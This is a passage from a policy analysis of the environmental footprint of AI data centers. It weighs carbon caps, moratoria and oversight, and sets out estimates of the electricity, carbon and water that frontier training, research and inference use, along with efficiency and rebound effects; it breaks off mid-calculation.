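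Under a cap on emissions, a ban on new data centers would lower the price of allowances but would not change total emissions, because other companies would use the allowances that the data centers hadn't. *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices* (Bruninx and Ovaere, 2022) describes this as the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed only moves the water elsewhere.

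The EU has capped emissions from its power plants since 2005, and the cap also covers flights within Europe, so data centers and airlines there already face the same limit on carbon. But cuts elsewhere don't fully offset extra emissions from data centers. When companies hold too many unused allowances, the system moves some into a reserve, and since 2023 it has permanently canceled part of that reserve. If new data centers use up spare allowances, fewer enter the reserve, fewer are canceled, and total emissions rise.

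Bruninx and Ovaere measure the leak as a ratio:

waterbed leakage = change in total emissions over the life of the system ÷ change in demand for allowances

A ratio of 0 means the cap holds perfectly, while a ratio of 1 means every extra ton of demand adds a ton of emissions. In their simulations of the 2018 rules, the ratio was close to 1 when demand changed many years before the surplus ran down. It was negative when demand changed after the surplus ran down, because companies that expect prices to rise cut their emissions now and save allowances for later. A new data center in Europe could therefore add a lot of carbon or none, depending on when it opens and what companies expect.

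The EU's carbon cap weakens the case for one of Tsougka and Warso's proposals, a binding emissions target for data centers. Once the surplus of allowances is gone, such a target would mostly move emissions from data centers to other companies. Their proposed target for energy use would still reduce strain on the grid, and lower allowance prices might make it easier for politicians to tighten the cap. The cap also does not cover water, metals or local air pollution.

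Virginia is now testing this in practice. The state has more than 35% of the world's hyperscale data centers, according to a state agency count reported by Argus Media. On 1 July 2026 it rejoined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), in which northeastern states cap emissions from their power plants and lower the cap to zero by 2050. While Virginia was outside RGGI, its power sector's emissions rose from 25.5 million tons in 2023 to 33.3 million in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia's Long-Awaited Return to RGGI Comes With New Challenges*. The 2025 figure is about 45% more than the state's full-year share of the 2026 cap. Virginia's power companies can buy allowances from other states, but then power plants there have to emit less.

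Allowance prices rose, as the theory predicts, and reached a record $47 a ton in April, according to Argus Media's *RGGI soars to historic highs* (2026), though traders suspected that speculation, hot weather and slow progress on renewables also contributed. The September auction cleared at $37.65 a ton and raised more than $1 billion, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026). At that price, allowances add about 2 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of gas power.

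RGGI's cap has two weak points. If the allowance price passes a trigger ($18.22 in 2026), the states release extra allowances from a reserve, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Rejoins RGGI*. Heavy demand from data centers can therefore raise total emissions until the reserve runs out, and one auction emptied a reserve of 7.85 million allowances. The cap also covers only power plants in member states. Modeling by Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, showed the company running its own plants less and buying more electricity from elsewhere, some of which may come from coal plants in states with no cap.

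Higher prices also put political pressure on the cap. The monthly charge for a typical household in Virginia was $2.39 in 2022 and may now reach about $13. The state plans to return 45% of the revenue to households and small businesses, so large users such as data centers would bear more of the cost. Even so, Canary Media's *Is it time to rethink the Northeast's cap-and-trade system?* reports that some people wonder whether the program is still worth it. The conservative American Action Forum's *Virginia Rejoining RGGI* says a carbon price is probably the most efficient way for the state to cut power-sector emissions, but criticizes Virginia for bringing it back haphazardly.

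Most American states have no cap on carbon emissions. A data center there that makes a gas plant run longer adds emissions that nobody else has to offset. Stopping the data center prevents those emissions unless the company builds somewhere with equally dirty electricity. Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) studied the similar risk of emissions moving outside the regions covered by carbon markets in *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*

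Many of the places where campaigners most want a halt have no carbon cap, the remedy these critics prefer. The critics' argument therefore supports passing a cap better than it supports doing nothing until one exists. If Congress won't price carbon, a moratorium may be the only restraint available, even if an economist would rank it among the worst options.

### Would AI repay the climate?

Some critics expect AI to prevent more emissions than it causes. Handy AI's *Are AI data centers stealing all your water?* quotes an IEA estimate that wide adoption of existing AI uses could save 1.4 gigatons of carbon dioxide by 2035, three to four times what data centers would emit. The IEA cautions that there is currently no momentum behind that adoption.

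Joshi collected 154 such claims from eight prominent sources for a study that Beyond Fossil Fuels published in February 2026, and sorted them by the kind of AI involved. Of these, 150 (97%) were about what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind or spot regrowing forests in satellite images. Only four were about general-purpose chatbots and similar tools. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document and amounted to statements that AI helps office staff get through their work, and none described a measured cut in emissions.

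Some well-known estimates of how much AI could reduce emissions had very little support. Google had said that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced this to a 2021 blog post in which the consulting firm BCG extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google also said that its rooftop mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 million tons of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. But that total included emissions avoided by solar panels that people would have installed without the tool.

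The study has limits. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft. Joshi counted narrow uses of generative AI as traditional AI, along with 17 claims whose type was unclear, which raises the 97% figure somewhat. The study also counts claims rather than tons saved, so a large saving counts the same as a trivial one. It leaves out the mathematical models behind the biggest estimates, including the IEA's, although Joshi argues that weak examples make those models doubtful too.

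Still, the study supports Luccioni and LaCroix's point that the AI that helps the climate is mostly not the AI that needs the new data centers. David Rolnick, who co-founded the nonprofit Climate Change AI, says "we can have the former without the latter." Joshi cites projections by Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

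Joshi's point supports some limits more than others. A halt on all new data centers would restrict wind forecasting as well as chatbots once existing sites filled up. A cap on training compute would hardly affect wind forecasting, because the forecasting models are small. Campaigners who cite Joshi therefore have a better argument for limiting the largest models than for the moratorium most of them want.

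Joshi's sources date from 2025 or earlier and contain little about science in general. Frontier models have since solved famous problems in mathematics, so it is no longer plausible that large models are useless to researchers. They might well speed up work on batteries or fusion. But faster research also helps oil companies find oil, and nobody has estimated the net effect on emissions. The fusion tools that Handy AI mentions, a reactor controller and a plasma simulator, are specialized programs, not chatbots.

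*Data Centers Are Easier on the Environment Than You Might Think*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that if people are going to use AI, there is no greener way to run it than in a data center, so blocking construction would do more harm than good. This is a reasonable argument about where computing should happen, but it assumes that people would use just as much AI without the new sites, whereas campaigners hope that blocking them would keep use lower.

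Critics can also argue that AI's benefits unrelated to the climate justify its footprint. Macdonald simply assumes that the benefits are vast. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* objects that there is little evidence of benefits, or of enough demand to justify the build-out, and cites an estimate that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make a profit. But companies can overbuild a useful technology, as they did with railways, so doubts about profits don't show that AI is useless. The stronger objection concerns who benefits. Food & Water Watch (2026) insists that AI must benefit everyone and not only the extremely wealthy, and a large total gain would not meet that standard by itself.

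### Oversight instead of a halt

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that pausing data center projects may calm a community temporarily but won't reduce demand for computing or stop projects already under way. By July 2026, at least 15 states had considered pauses and at least 100 localities had approved them. Brookings wants companies to disclose what their sites use, through audits, reporting rules or community benefit agreements (contracts that promise local people benefits in return for a project). It also wants states to protect other customers' electricity bills with enforceable rules, because it considers companies' voluntary pledges inadequate.

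Brookings accepts moratoria if governments use the time to gather data, hold public meetings and negotiate with developers. The more moderate campaigners want something similar, though the two sides disagree about the details. For example, Brookings welcomes the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Food & Water Watch calls a false solution.

Campaigners can reply that a town has the most bargaining power before construction starts, so it makes sense to stop first and negotiate afterwards. They can also point out that Brookings proposes no limit on emissions or water use, so the industry's total footprint could keep growing.

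Some critics on the left also want oversight, but of AI itself. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that won't give the public control over how AI develops. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes a Vox headline on why the shortcut appeals to people: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." If that is right, a carbon price and better water reporting won't satisfy many of the protesters.

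New York has tried to combine a pause with the work that Brookings asks for. Under a 2026 executive order, the state will stop issuing environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year while the Department of Environmental Conservation identifies possible rules. If the department finishes in time, the state could let construction resume under those rules without setting a ceiling.

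## How large the footprint is, and how much belongs to frontier models

New York's rules will depend partly on how much electricity and water data centers use. The first premise of the case for a limit, that scaling frontier AI does serious environmental harm, also depends partly on this. Data centers already use roughly as much electricity as Germany, and their use is growing fast. But in 2025 the five leading developers of frontier models probably accounted for only about a seventh of that electricity, and the final training runs for their released models probably accounted for 1% or 2% of the total.

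### Electricity now and in 2030

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, with consumption at AI-focused sites up 50%. It projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. That is almost the same as the 945 TWh projected a year earlier in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Companies have since announced far more construction, but shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips limit how much of it they can finish.

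*Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation by an IEA analyst (Kauf 2026), projects that AI-focused data centers will triple their electricity consumption by 2030, while conventional ones will add 40%. Those growth rates and the two totals imply that AI-focused data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, accounting for nearly three-quarters of the growth in data center consumption. These figures are only a proxy for AI's consumption, since some AI runs in conventional data centers.

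The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. AI servers would use 55% of the 2030 total, not counting cooling. On this projection, data centers would cause a third of the growth in American electricity demand.

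The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues expect the United States alone to add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the IEA expects the whole world to add 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. In its 2025 report the IEA projected only about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030.

### Why the estimates differ

Smith and colleagues estimate electricity use from market researchers' figures for the servers that companies have bought and expect to buy. They assume how long each server will last and how much power it will draw, then add cooling and other overheads. The IEA applies a similar method to the whole world. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from a research institute that electric utilities fund, instead starts from existing and announced data center projects and assumes how many will be finished and how heavily they will be used. Its range for 2030 is roughly 390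 to 800 TWh, 60% higher than its previous scenarios. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, considers the Berkeley method the best technical baseline for American demand and the IEA's the best for global context, though less useful for finding where local grids will struggle.

The Berkeley forecast is probably too high for two reasons. It doesn't model shortages of grid power, so it assumes there will be enough electricity for all the chips that companies expect to install. It also assigns all the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's, to American data centers, because the researchers had no data on how many went abroad. When they cut forecast chip shipments by 15%, the total for 2030 fell to 578 TWh.

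A more obscure assumption matters even more. Servers that answer users' requests need enough capacity for the busiest hour, so they spend much of the day waiting, and they draw power while they wait. The model calculates

average power = (power when busy × share of time busy) + (power when idle × share of time idle)

For example, a server with a maximum rating of 10 kW might draw 8 kW when busy. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 such servers will be busy about 20% of the time and draw 20% of their rating when idle. The average is then 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 kW, half of it from idle time. If both percentages are 30%, the average rises 40%, to 4.5 kW, with no additional servers. In the full model, this change adds 133 TWh to American consumption in 2030, more than two-thirds of what all the country's data centers used in 2024. Some industry experts told the researchers that idle servers might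 draw as much as 50% of their rating, while a chip architect supported the original 20%.

People also overstate the footprint by treating power capacity as consumption. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Running at full power for a year, they would use 263 TWh, far more than the 170 TWh implied by the IEA's figures. But many of those sites opened during the year, and few ever run at full power. Using grid connections as the measure overstates consumption even more. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use about half the connection capacity they request, so the 649 TWh they forecast corresponds to 148 GW of connections but an average draw of only 74 GW. Multiplying the connections by the hours in a year would give twice the forecast consumption.

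### Carbon and water

The IEA expects data centers' emissions to double to around 350 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. That implies around 175 million tons now, which is consistent with Ostrovsky's statement that data centers cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. If AI-focused sites emit in proportion to the electricity they use, they account for about 60 million tons, within the range of 33 to 80 million that Joshi cites for AI.

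Average emissions per unit of electricity can understate the emissions from new demand. EPRI finds that under its reference policies, natural gas supplies most of the additional electricity for American data centers. If gas met all the growth the IEA expects worldwide by 2030, annual emissions would rise by about 230 million tons. The IEA projects that emissions will double more slowly than this, which depends on much of the new electricity coming from cleaner sources.

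Estimates of water use vary more, partly because some count consumption and others count withdrawals. Consumption is water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to its source. Withdrawals also include water that a power plant takes from a river and puts back warmer. Belshaw, in *Oh I'm using more energy*, quotes the UN Environment Programme's warning that AI's water demand, measured as withdrawals, could reach 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters in 2027, more than half of Britain's annual use.

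Water consumption is much lower. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour for on-site cooling and 0.6 liters for generating power from gas. At those rates, using 170 TWh would consume about 0.4 billion cubic meters of water. At the rate for Olmo 3, it would consume about half that.

All American data centers together consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023, according to Masley's figures, which Willison quotes. AI data centers consumed as much water as it takes to support the lifestyles of 25,000 Americans, and by 2030 they might consume enough for 250,000. The AI estimate is less than a twentieth of the total for all data centers, which suggests that it includes water used for cooling but leaves out water used by power plants. Even if AI's actual consumption were several times the estimate, it would be small for a country of 340 million people.

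### Adding up one training run

Grok 4 shows how much a single frontier training run contributes. Epoch AI's estimate of 310,000 MWh for 246 million chip-hours works out to 1.26 kW per chip, including its share of servers and cooling. If xAI used 200,000 chips, the run drew about 252 MW and lasted 1,230 hours, or 51 days:

252 MW × 1,230 hours ≈ 310,000 MWh

The site ran largely on gas, which emits 0.49 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh:

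310,000 MWh × 0.49 tons per MWh ≈ 152,000 tons

The United States emits about 4.9 billion tons a year, based on Epoch AI's figure of 14.3 tons per American and a population of 340 million. Training Grok 4 emitted about 0.003% of that, or what the country emits in 16 minutes. It used 0.06% of the electricity that the world's data centers used in 2025. Its emissions equaled those of about 10,600 Americans in a year, which is a lot for one product but far too little to affect the climate measurably.

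AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports a Stanford estimate of only 72,816 tons for the same run. Emissions that low from 310,000 MWh would require electricity about half as carbon-intensive as gas power, so Stanford must have assumed less energy, a cleaner supply or both. Under either estimate, the run's share of American emissions is tiny.

These figures cover only the final training run. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. If the same was true of Grok 4, the research behind it, including the final run, emitted between 0.7 and 1.5 million tons, though some of that research presumably helped with later models too.

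Future training runs could have a much larger footprint. Epoch AI projects that the largest in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. A 10 GW run lasting 100 days would use 24 TWh, which is 77 times as much as Grok 4's training used and about 2.5% of the IEA's forecast for all data centers that year. If gas supplied all the power, the run would emit nearly 12 million tons. A handful of developers training at that scale would noticeably increase the industry's total.

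### Training, research and use

Any estimate of how much of AI's electricity goes to frontier models has to combine several uncertain shares. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and guesses that the frontier labs inside Google and Meta had about another 15%. The midpoint for all five labs is about 40%.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Press reports that Epoch AI used suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. TechSpot reports a wider gap in OpenAI's accounts, with $19.2 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue. However, the research budget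 also pays for staff.

The table assumes that all five labs split their compute evenly, that final runs take 10% to 23% of research, and that electricity use is proportional to compute.

| Use of AI compute in 2025 | Share of AI's total | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs at the five labs | 2–5% | 3–8 |
| Other research at the five labs | 15–18% | 26–31 |
| Inference at the five labs | 20% | 34 |
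| Everyone else's AI | 60% | 102 |

These estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The leading labs tend to have newer chips, which do more calculations per watt, so their share of electricity is probably smaller than their share of compute. OpenAI's 1.9 GW was about 6% of the world's AI power capacity, while Epoch AI puts its share of working compute at 10% to 15%. But a chip in a training run is busy about 80% of the time and uses more electricity than one sitting idle between user requests, which would raise the share for training.

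The last row of the table includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, smaller companies' language models, image generators, and models for biology and robotics. Most of this computing is inference (running finished models), which helps explain why inference has a larger share in industry-wide estimates than at OpenAI. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power used by American AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that inference already takes 80% to 90% of AI computing.

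The split also differs by product. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that training accounts for about a third of the footprint of AI video generators in 2026. That share is uncertain because it depends on an assumed 20 to 40 retraining runs a year across the industry and on training estimates scaled up from small open models.

At current levels of use, a limit on model scale would therefore leave most of the environmental harm in place. A cap on final training runs would directly restrict at most about 5% of AI's electricity use, which is less than 2% of all data centers' use. A cap on all research at the five labs would cover about 20% of AI's use, or 7% of data centers'. Shutting down the five labs completely would have cut data centers' electricity use in 2025 by only about 14%, assuming nobody else took over their chips.

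The indirect effect could be much larger. Companies build data centers partly because they expect better models to attract more users, and a larger model uses more energy for each answer. If a cap kept models at their present size, some of the expected electricity demand might not appear. But developers could also improve small models' answers by having them reason for longer, which would use less electricity in training but more in inference. The IEA and Berkeley forecasts don't separate demand that depends on larger models from demand that existing ones would attract anyway, so they can't show which effect would be bigger.

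The leading labs' share is also rising. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that compute and keep growing at those relative rates, they will have 40% after two and a half years. A limit on frontier developers would then affect much more of AI's footprint than it would have in 2025.

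### Why small requests add up to a large total

Google has published the only detailed company figure for energy use per request, according to Brainpool AI, an AI consultancy. A median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT, which Willison equates to watching Netflix for five to ten seconds. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

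Harder tasks use far more energy. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a benchmark of 30 models in which a short request to GPT-4o used about 0.42 Wh, while a long prompt to a reasoning model such as o3 or DeepSeek-R1 used more than 33 Wh. The IEA says that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks.

In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley uses figures for text prompts to argue that people should stop feeling guilty about chatbots. He calculates that an average prompt causes less than 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, even including training, hardware, cooling and idle chips. Sending 100 prompts a day would therefore add less than 0.07%. An average American's daily water footprint is about 800,000 times that of a prompt. He argues that people who want to help the climate can do much more by changing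 how they travel, heat their homes and eat.

Masley's argument about individual use has held up well. He first made it with an energy figure about ten times higher than newer estimates. Willison notes that Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, checked the numbers separately and also stopped worrying about individual use. By Ostrovsky's figures, an American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its energy use. In 2026 Masley told the Carnegie Endowment that he knew of no major researcher who had found otherwise.

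Belshaw, who worked on a Friends of the Earth report about AI, calls this "whataboutism". He objects that companies push AI into everything, so users are almost forced to use it. That is a fair complaint about choice, but the added text generation uses little energy. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with simple AI text would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now.

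Chatbot messages alone can't account for the electricity used at AI-focused sites. If a billion people each sent ten messages a day at 0.6 Wh per message, they would use 2.2 TWh a year, a little over 1% of the total. The rest goes to heavier tasks, research, training, social media feeds and idle chips. If 100 million people each gave an agent 50 tasks a day at 30 Wh per task, the agents would use 55 TWh a year, 25 times as much as the chatbot messages.

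This also explains why two estimates of AI search differ so widely. Luccioni and LaCroix cite 200 GW for turning every Google search into an agent's task. That is about 1,750 TWh a year, more than 400 times the IEA's figure for simple text. Both could be right, since the tasks are so different. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which leaves capacity for much more agent use.

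Masley's conclusion about an individual's chatbot use therefore has little bearing on the industry as a whole. It doesn't cover a programmer who runs several agents all day, or show that companies' decisions about what to build have trivial effects. Knowable Magazine sensibly distinguishes the two, calling text and image generation a "mere sliver" of a person's footprint but reporting that experts put the main responsibility on technology companies.

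### Harm near the sites

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a power plant emits it, so global totals are the right measure for the climate. National averages are a poor measure of local pollution and water shortages, because a severe problem in one neighborhood may not show up in them.

xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis. To avoid waiting for the grid, the company quickly installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, and brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The spike in nitrogen dioxide that followed, which University of Tennessee researchers found in an analysis for *TIME*, is evidence of pollution and not of illness, but people living near the site got the exhaust whether or not they ever used Grok.

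The Memphis case links frontier scaling to local harm more directly than most, because xAI rushed to install the turbines so it could train a larger model. But the harm came from the power supply. xAI has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and neighbors would breathe the same exhaust from those turbines whichever company's model was running.

More sites may follow xAI's example. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centers with 15 to 27 GW of power by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is more than 100 times the initial capacity at Memphis. Ostrovsky points out that many data centers are far from densely populated areas or draw power from the grid. But Kauf shows that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Since 65 km is a long way for exhaust to travel, this doesn't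 mean that most of those cities will have Memphis's problem.

In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, a year of severe drought in the area. The figure comes from city records that became public in 2022 after a legal fight over their release. The water use was negligible nationally, and most of it had nothing to do with frontier AI, because ChatGPT did not yet exist and the servers ran Google's ordinary services.

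A site that drew a steady 100 MW and consumed 1.8 liters of cooling water per kilowatt-hour would use about 4.3 million liters a day. A large river could easily supply that, but a small town's wells might not. With a closed system like the one at the Olmo 3 data center, the same site could use almost no cooling water. Local harm depends heavily on the place and the equipment, so it is better evidence for restricting particular sites than for limiting the size of models.

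### What companies still don't publish

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) infers computing power from spending and electrical capacity, with some guesswork. Of the five leading labs, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over several years. Its figures rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, but they don't show how much electricity it used.

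Figures for individual models are also incomplete. *Position* (2026) lists the training emissions and water use of major models from 2020 to 2024, labelling each figure as disclosed, estimated or missing. Mistral AI published a peer-reviewed life-cycle study but, as *Expert Assessment* points out, did not publish the energy consumption behind it. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is for a median text prompt, so it doesn't cover the long reasoning, video and agent tasks that probably drive the growth in energy use.

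The split between training, research and inference matters most for a compute cap, and outsiders know it mainly from leaked accounts and the filings of two Chinese companies that went public. Smith and colleagues also lacked reliable data on how busy inference servers are, how long AI chips last and where companies install their custom chips. A few months of metered electricity data from a handful of large sites, broken down by type of work, would probably narrow the forecasts more than another model could.

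Academic research doesn't fill the gap. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Energy and carbon dioxide accounted for 72% of them, while fewer than 5% addressed water, and studies of materials, land and biodiversity were rare. Only 11% examined systemic effects such as rebound. The review found that 82% of the studies judged AI's environmental impact to be positive, but this is largely because so many evaluated applications designed to help the environment, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of data centers.

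## Whether efficiency and clean power make a ceiling unnecessary

The case for a limit also depends on milder measures being insufficient. The two most important are more efficient computing and cleaner electricity. Efficiency has worked before. In the 2010s, data centers came to do several times as much work while using hardly any more electricity.

### The plateau of the 2010s

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that the world's data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same years, the number of compute instances (virtual machines that customers run on shared servers) rose by about 550%.

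In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), Jonathan Koomey summarized his research with colleagues on how data centers became more efficient. Operators ran about five times as many jobs on each server, so they needed only 30% more servers. The servers' energy intensity fell by three-quarters. Power usage effectiveness (PUE, the ratio of total energy to computing energy) fell by a quarter as overheads shrank. Altogether, the energy used per compute instance fell by about 20% a year.

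Google wrote in *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* that the study had validated its efforts. The researchers were more careful, saying that existing technology could hold electricity use roughly flat through the next doubling of demand for computing if companies and governments kept working to improve efficiency. At the growth rate of the 2010s, that demand would have doubled again by about 2021.

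By 2025 data centers were using more than twice as much electricity as in 2018. Some of the earlier savings, such as those from putting idle servers to use, can't be repeated. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, can't go below 1. The largest companies already report about 1.1, so eliminating cooling and other overhead would save them only about another 9%.

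Chips and software have kept improving, though. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by half. If both estimates are right, the energy used per unit of compute fell by about half that year, a much faster gain than the one that produced the plateau. But demand for compute grew faster than efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If total compute grew at that rate, energy per unit of compute would have to fall by 60% every year to keep electricity use flat.

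### What counts as rebound

The basic arithmetic is

total energy = number of calculations × energy per calculation

A rise in energy use after computing becomes more efficient doesn't prove a rebound effect, though people often cite it as proof, because the amount of computing might have grown anyway. Suppose a site halves its energy per calculation while its number of calculations quadruples, so its consumption doubles from 100 MWh to 200 MWh. If the calculations quadrupled only because computing got cheaper, efficiency caused the extra 100 MWh. But if new users would have quadrupled them anyway, there was no rebound, and the site would have used 400 MWh without the efficiency gain.

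Economists define rebound as the part of the expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If a site uses 100 MWh, halving the energy per calculation should save 50 MWh. If cheaper computing then leads to 20% more calculations, the site uses 60 MWh and saves only 40. The lost 10 MWh is 20% of the expected saving, so the rebound is 20%. If calculations double, the saving disappears and the rebound is 100%. A rebound above 100%, which means energy use rises, is called Jevons' paradox after William Stanley Jevons, whose 1865 book on coal called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024). NRDC's *Is the Rebound Effect for Real?* distinguishes this "backfire" from milder rebound, which leaves part of the saving intact.

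Rebound usually happens because efficiency lowers prices, and electricity is a small part of the price of AI. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Over five years, operating costs are about a tenth of the total, so halving electricity use would lower the total by at most about 5%. Saving energy alone should therefore attract little extra demand.

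Many companies are limited by power rather than money. If the owner of a site with a 100 MW grid connection installs chips that are twice as efficient, they will probably use the full 100 MW again and do twice the computing. The rebound is then close to 100%, whatever the price of electricity.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, describe several less direct kinds of rebound. For example, Apple's AI features ran only on its newest iPhones, which gave people a reason to replace phones that still worked. People might also spend the time saved by a household robot on shopping or travel. As evidence of direct rebound, they note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though its chips had become more efficient. That increase is consistent with rebound, but it could also have happened because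 people simply wanted more AI.

Luccioni and colleagues concede that Jevons' paradox has "notable conceptual and empirical limitations" when applied to technologies like AI, and that efficiency alone was largely enough in the past. They also cite Koomey and Masanet, who point out that similar alarms about computing's energy use during the dot-com boom proved false. But they argue that AI need not repeat that history. They recommend disclosure, efficiency labels and policies that make resources more expensive, and they mention limits on the scale of AI only as an idea at the fringes of the field. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* reads the paper as a case for regulation over voluntary pledges, which seems right, though such regulation need not include a ceiling.

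*Expert Assessment* goes further and claims that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains and that the net effect on the environment is negative. Establishing the net effect would require estimating how much AI people would have used without the gains.

### Cheaper does not mean less energy

Measured by price, AI has become much more efficient. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents.

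A 13-fold annual fall in price does not mean that the energy required falls 13-fold too. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper to buy or competition squeezes profit margins, and neither necessarily saves electricity. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, but that figure doesn't measure how much power the chips draw.

The figure also holds performance fixed, while customers often want the best model available. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Roodman's analysis doesn't measure the average price of AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running frontier models was rising three- to eighteenfold.

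The median text prompt to Gemini used 33 times less energy than a year earlier, according to a Google article quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). Like Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, this excludes agents and video.

Google's data centers as a whole delivered more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, but their total electricity consumption still rose 27% in 2024, according to the company's own report, cited in *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026). A sixfold gain in five years is about 43% a year. If the gain was steady, Google's computing must have grown by about 80% in 2024 to raise consumption by 27%.

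### Will reasoning models absorb every saving?

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that demand will not level off this time. It attributes the plateau of the 2010s partly to saturation. Search, social media and streaming each grew quickly and then slowed because people have only so many hours to use them. Early language models were limited by a shortage of good public text, which made it sensible to build smaller, more efficient models.

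They argue that reasoning models avoid both limits. A model that works through a problem in steps can often do better by taking more steps, or by trying several approaches and dropping the bad ones. During training, it can attempt problems, have another model grade its answers, and learn from the results without any new human text. Each extra unit of computing can therefore improve the model or its answers.

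Rebound requires an efficiency gain and demand that grows in response, and Wiesner and colleagues think reasoning makes that demand "virtually unbounded". They expect that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, companies would use the savings for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is a good example.

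But a model that can use unlimited computing still needs someone willing to pay for it. Suppose that *C* units of computing on a task are worth *a* × ln *C* to a customer, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value. If a unit costs *p*, the customer keeps buying until the next unit is worth only what it costs:

*a* ÷ *C* = *p*, so *C* = *a* ÷ *p*

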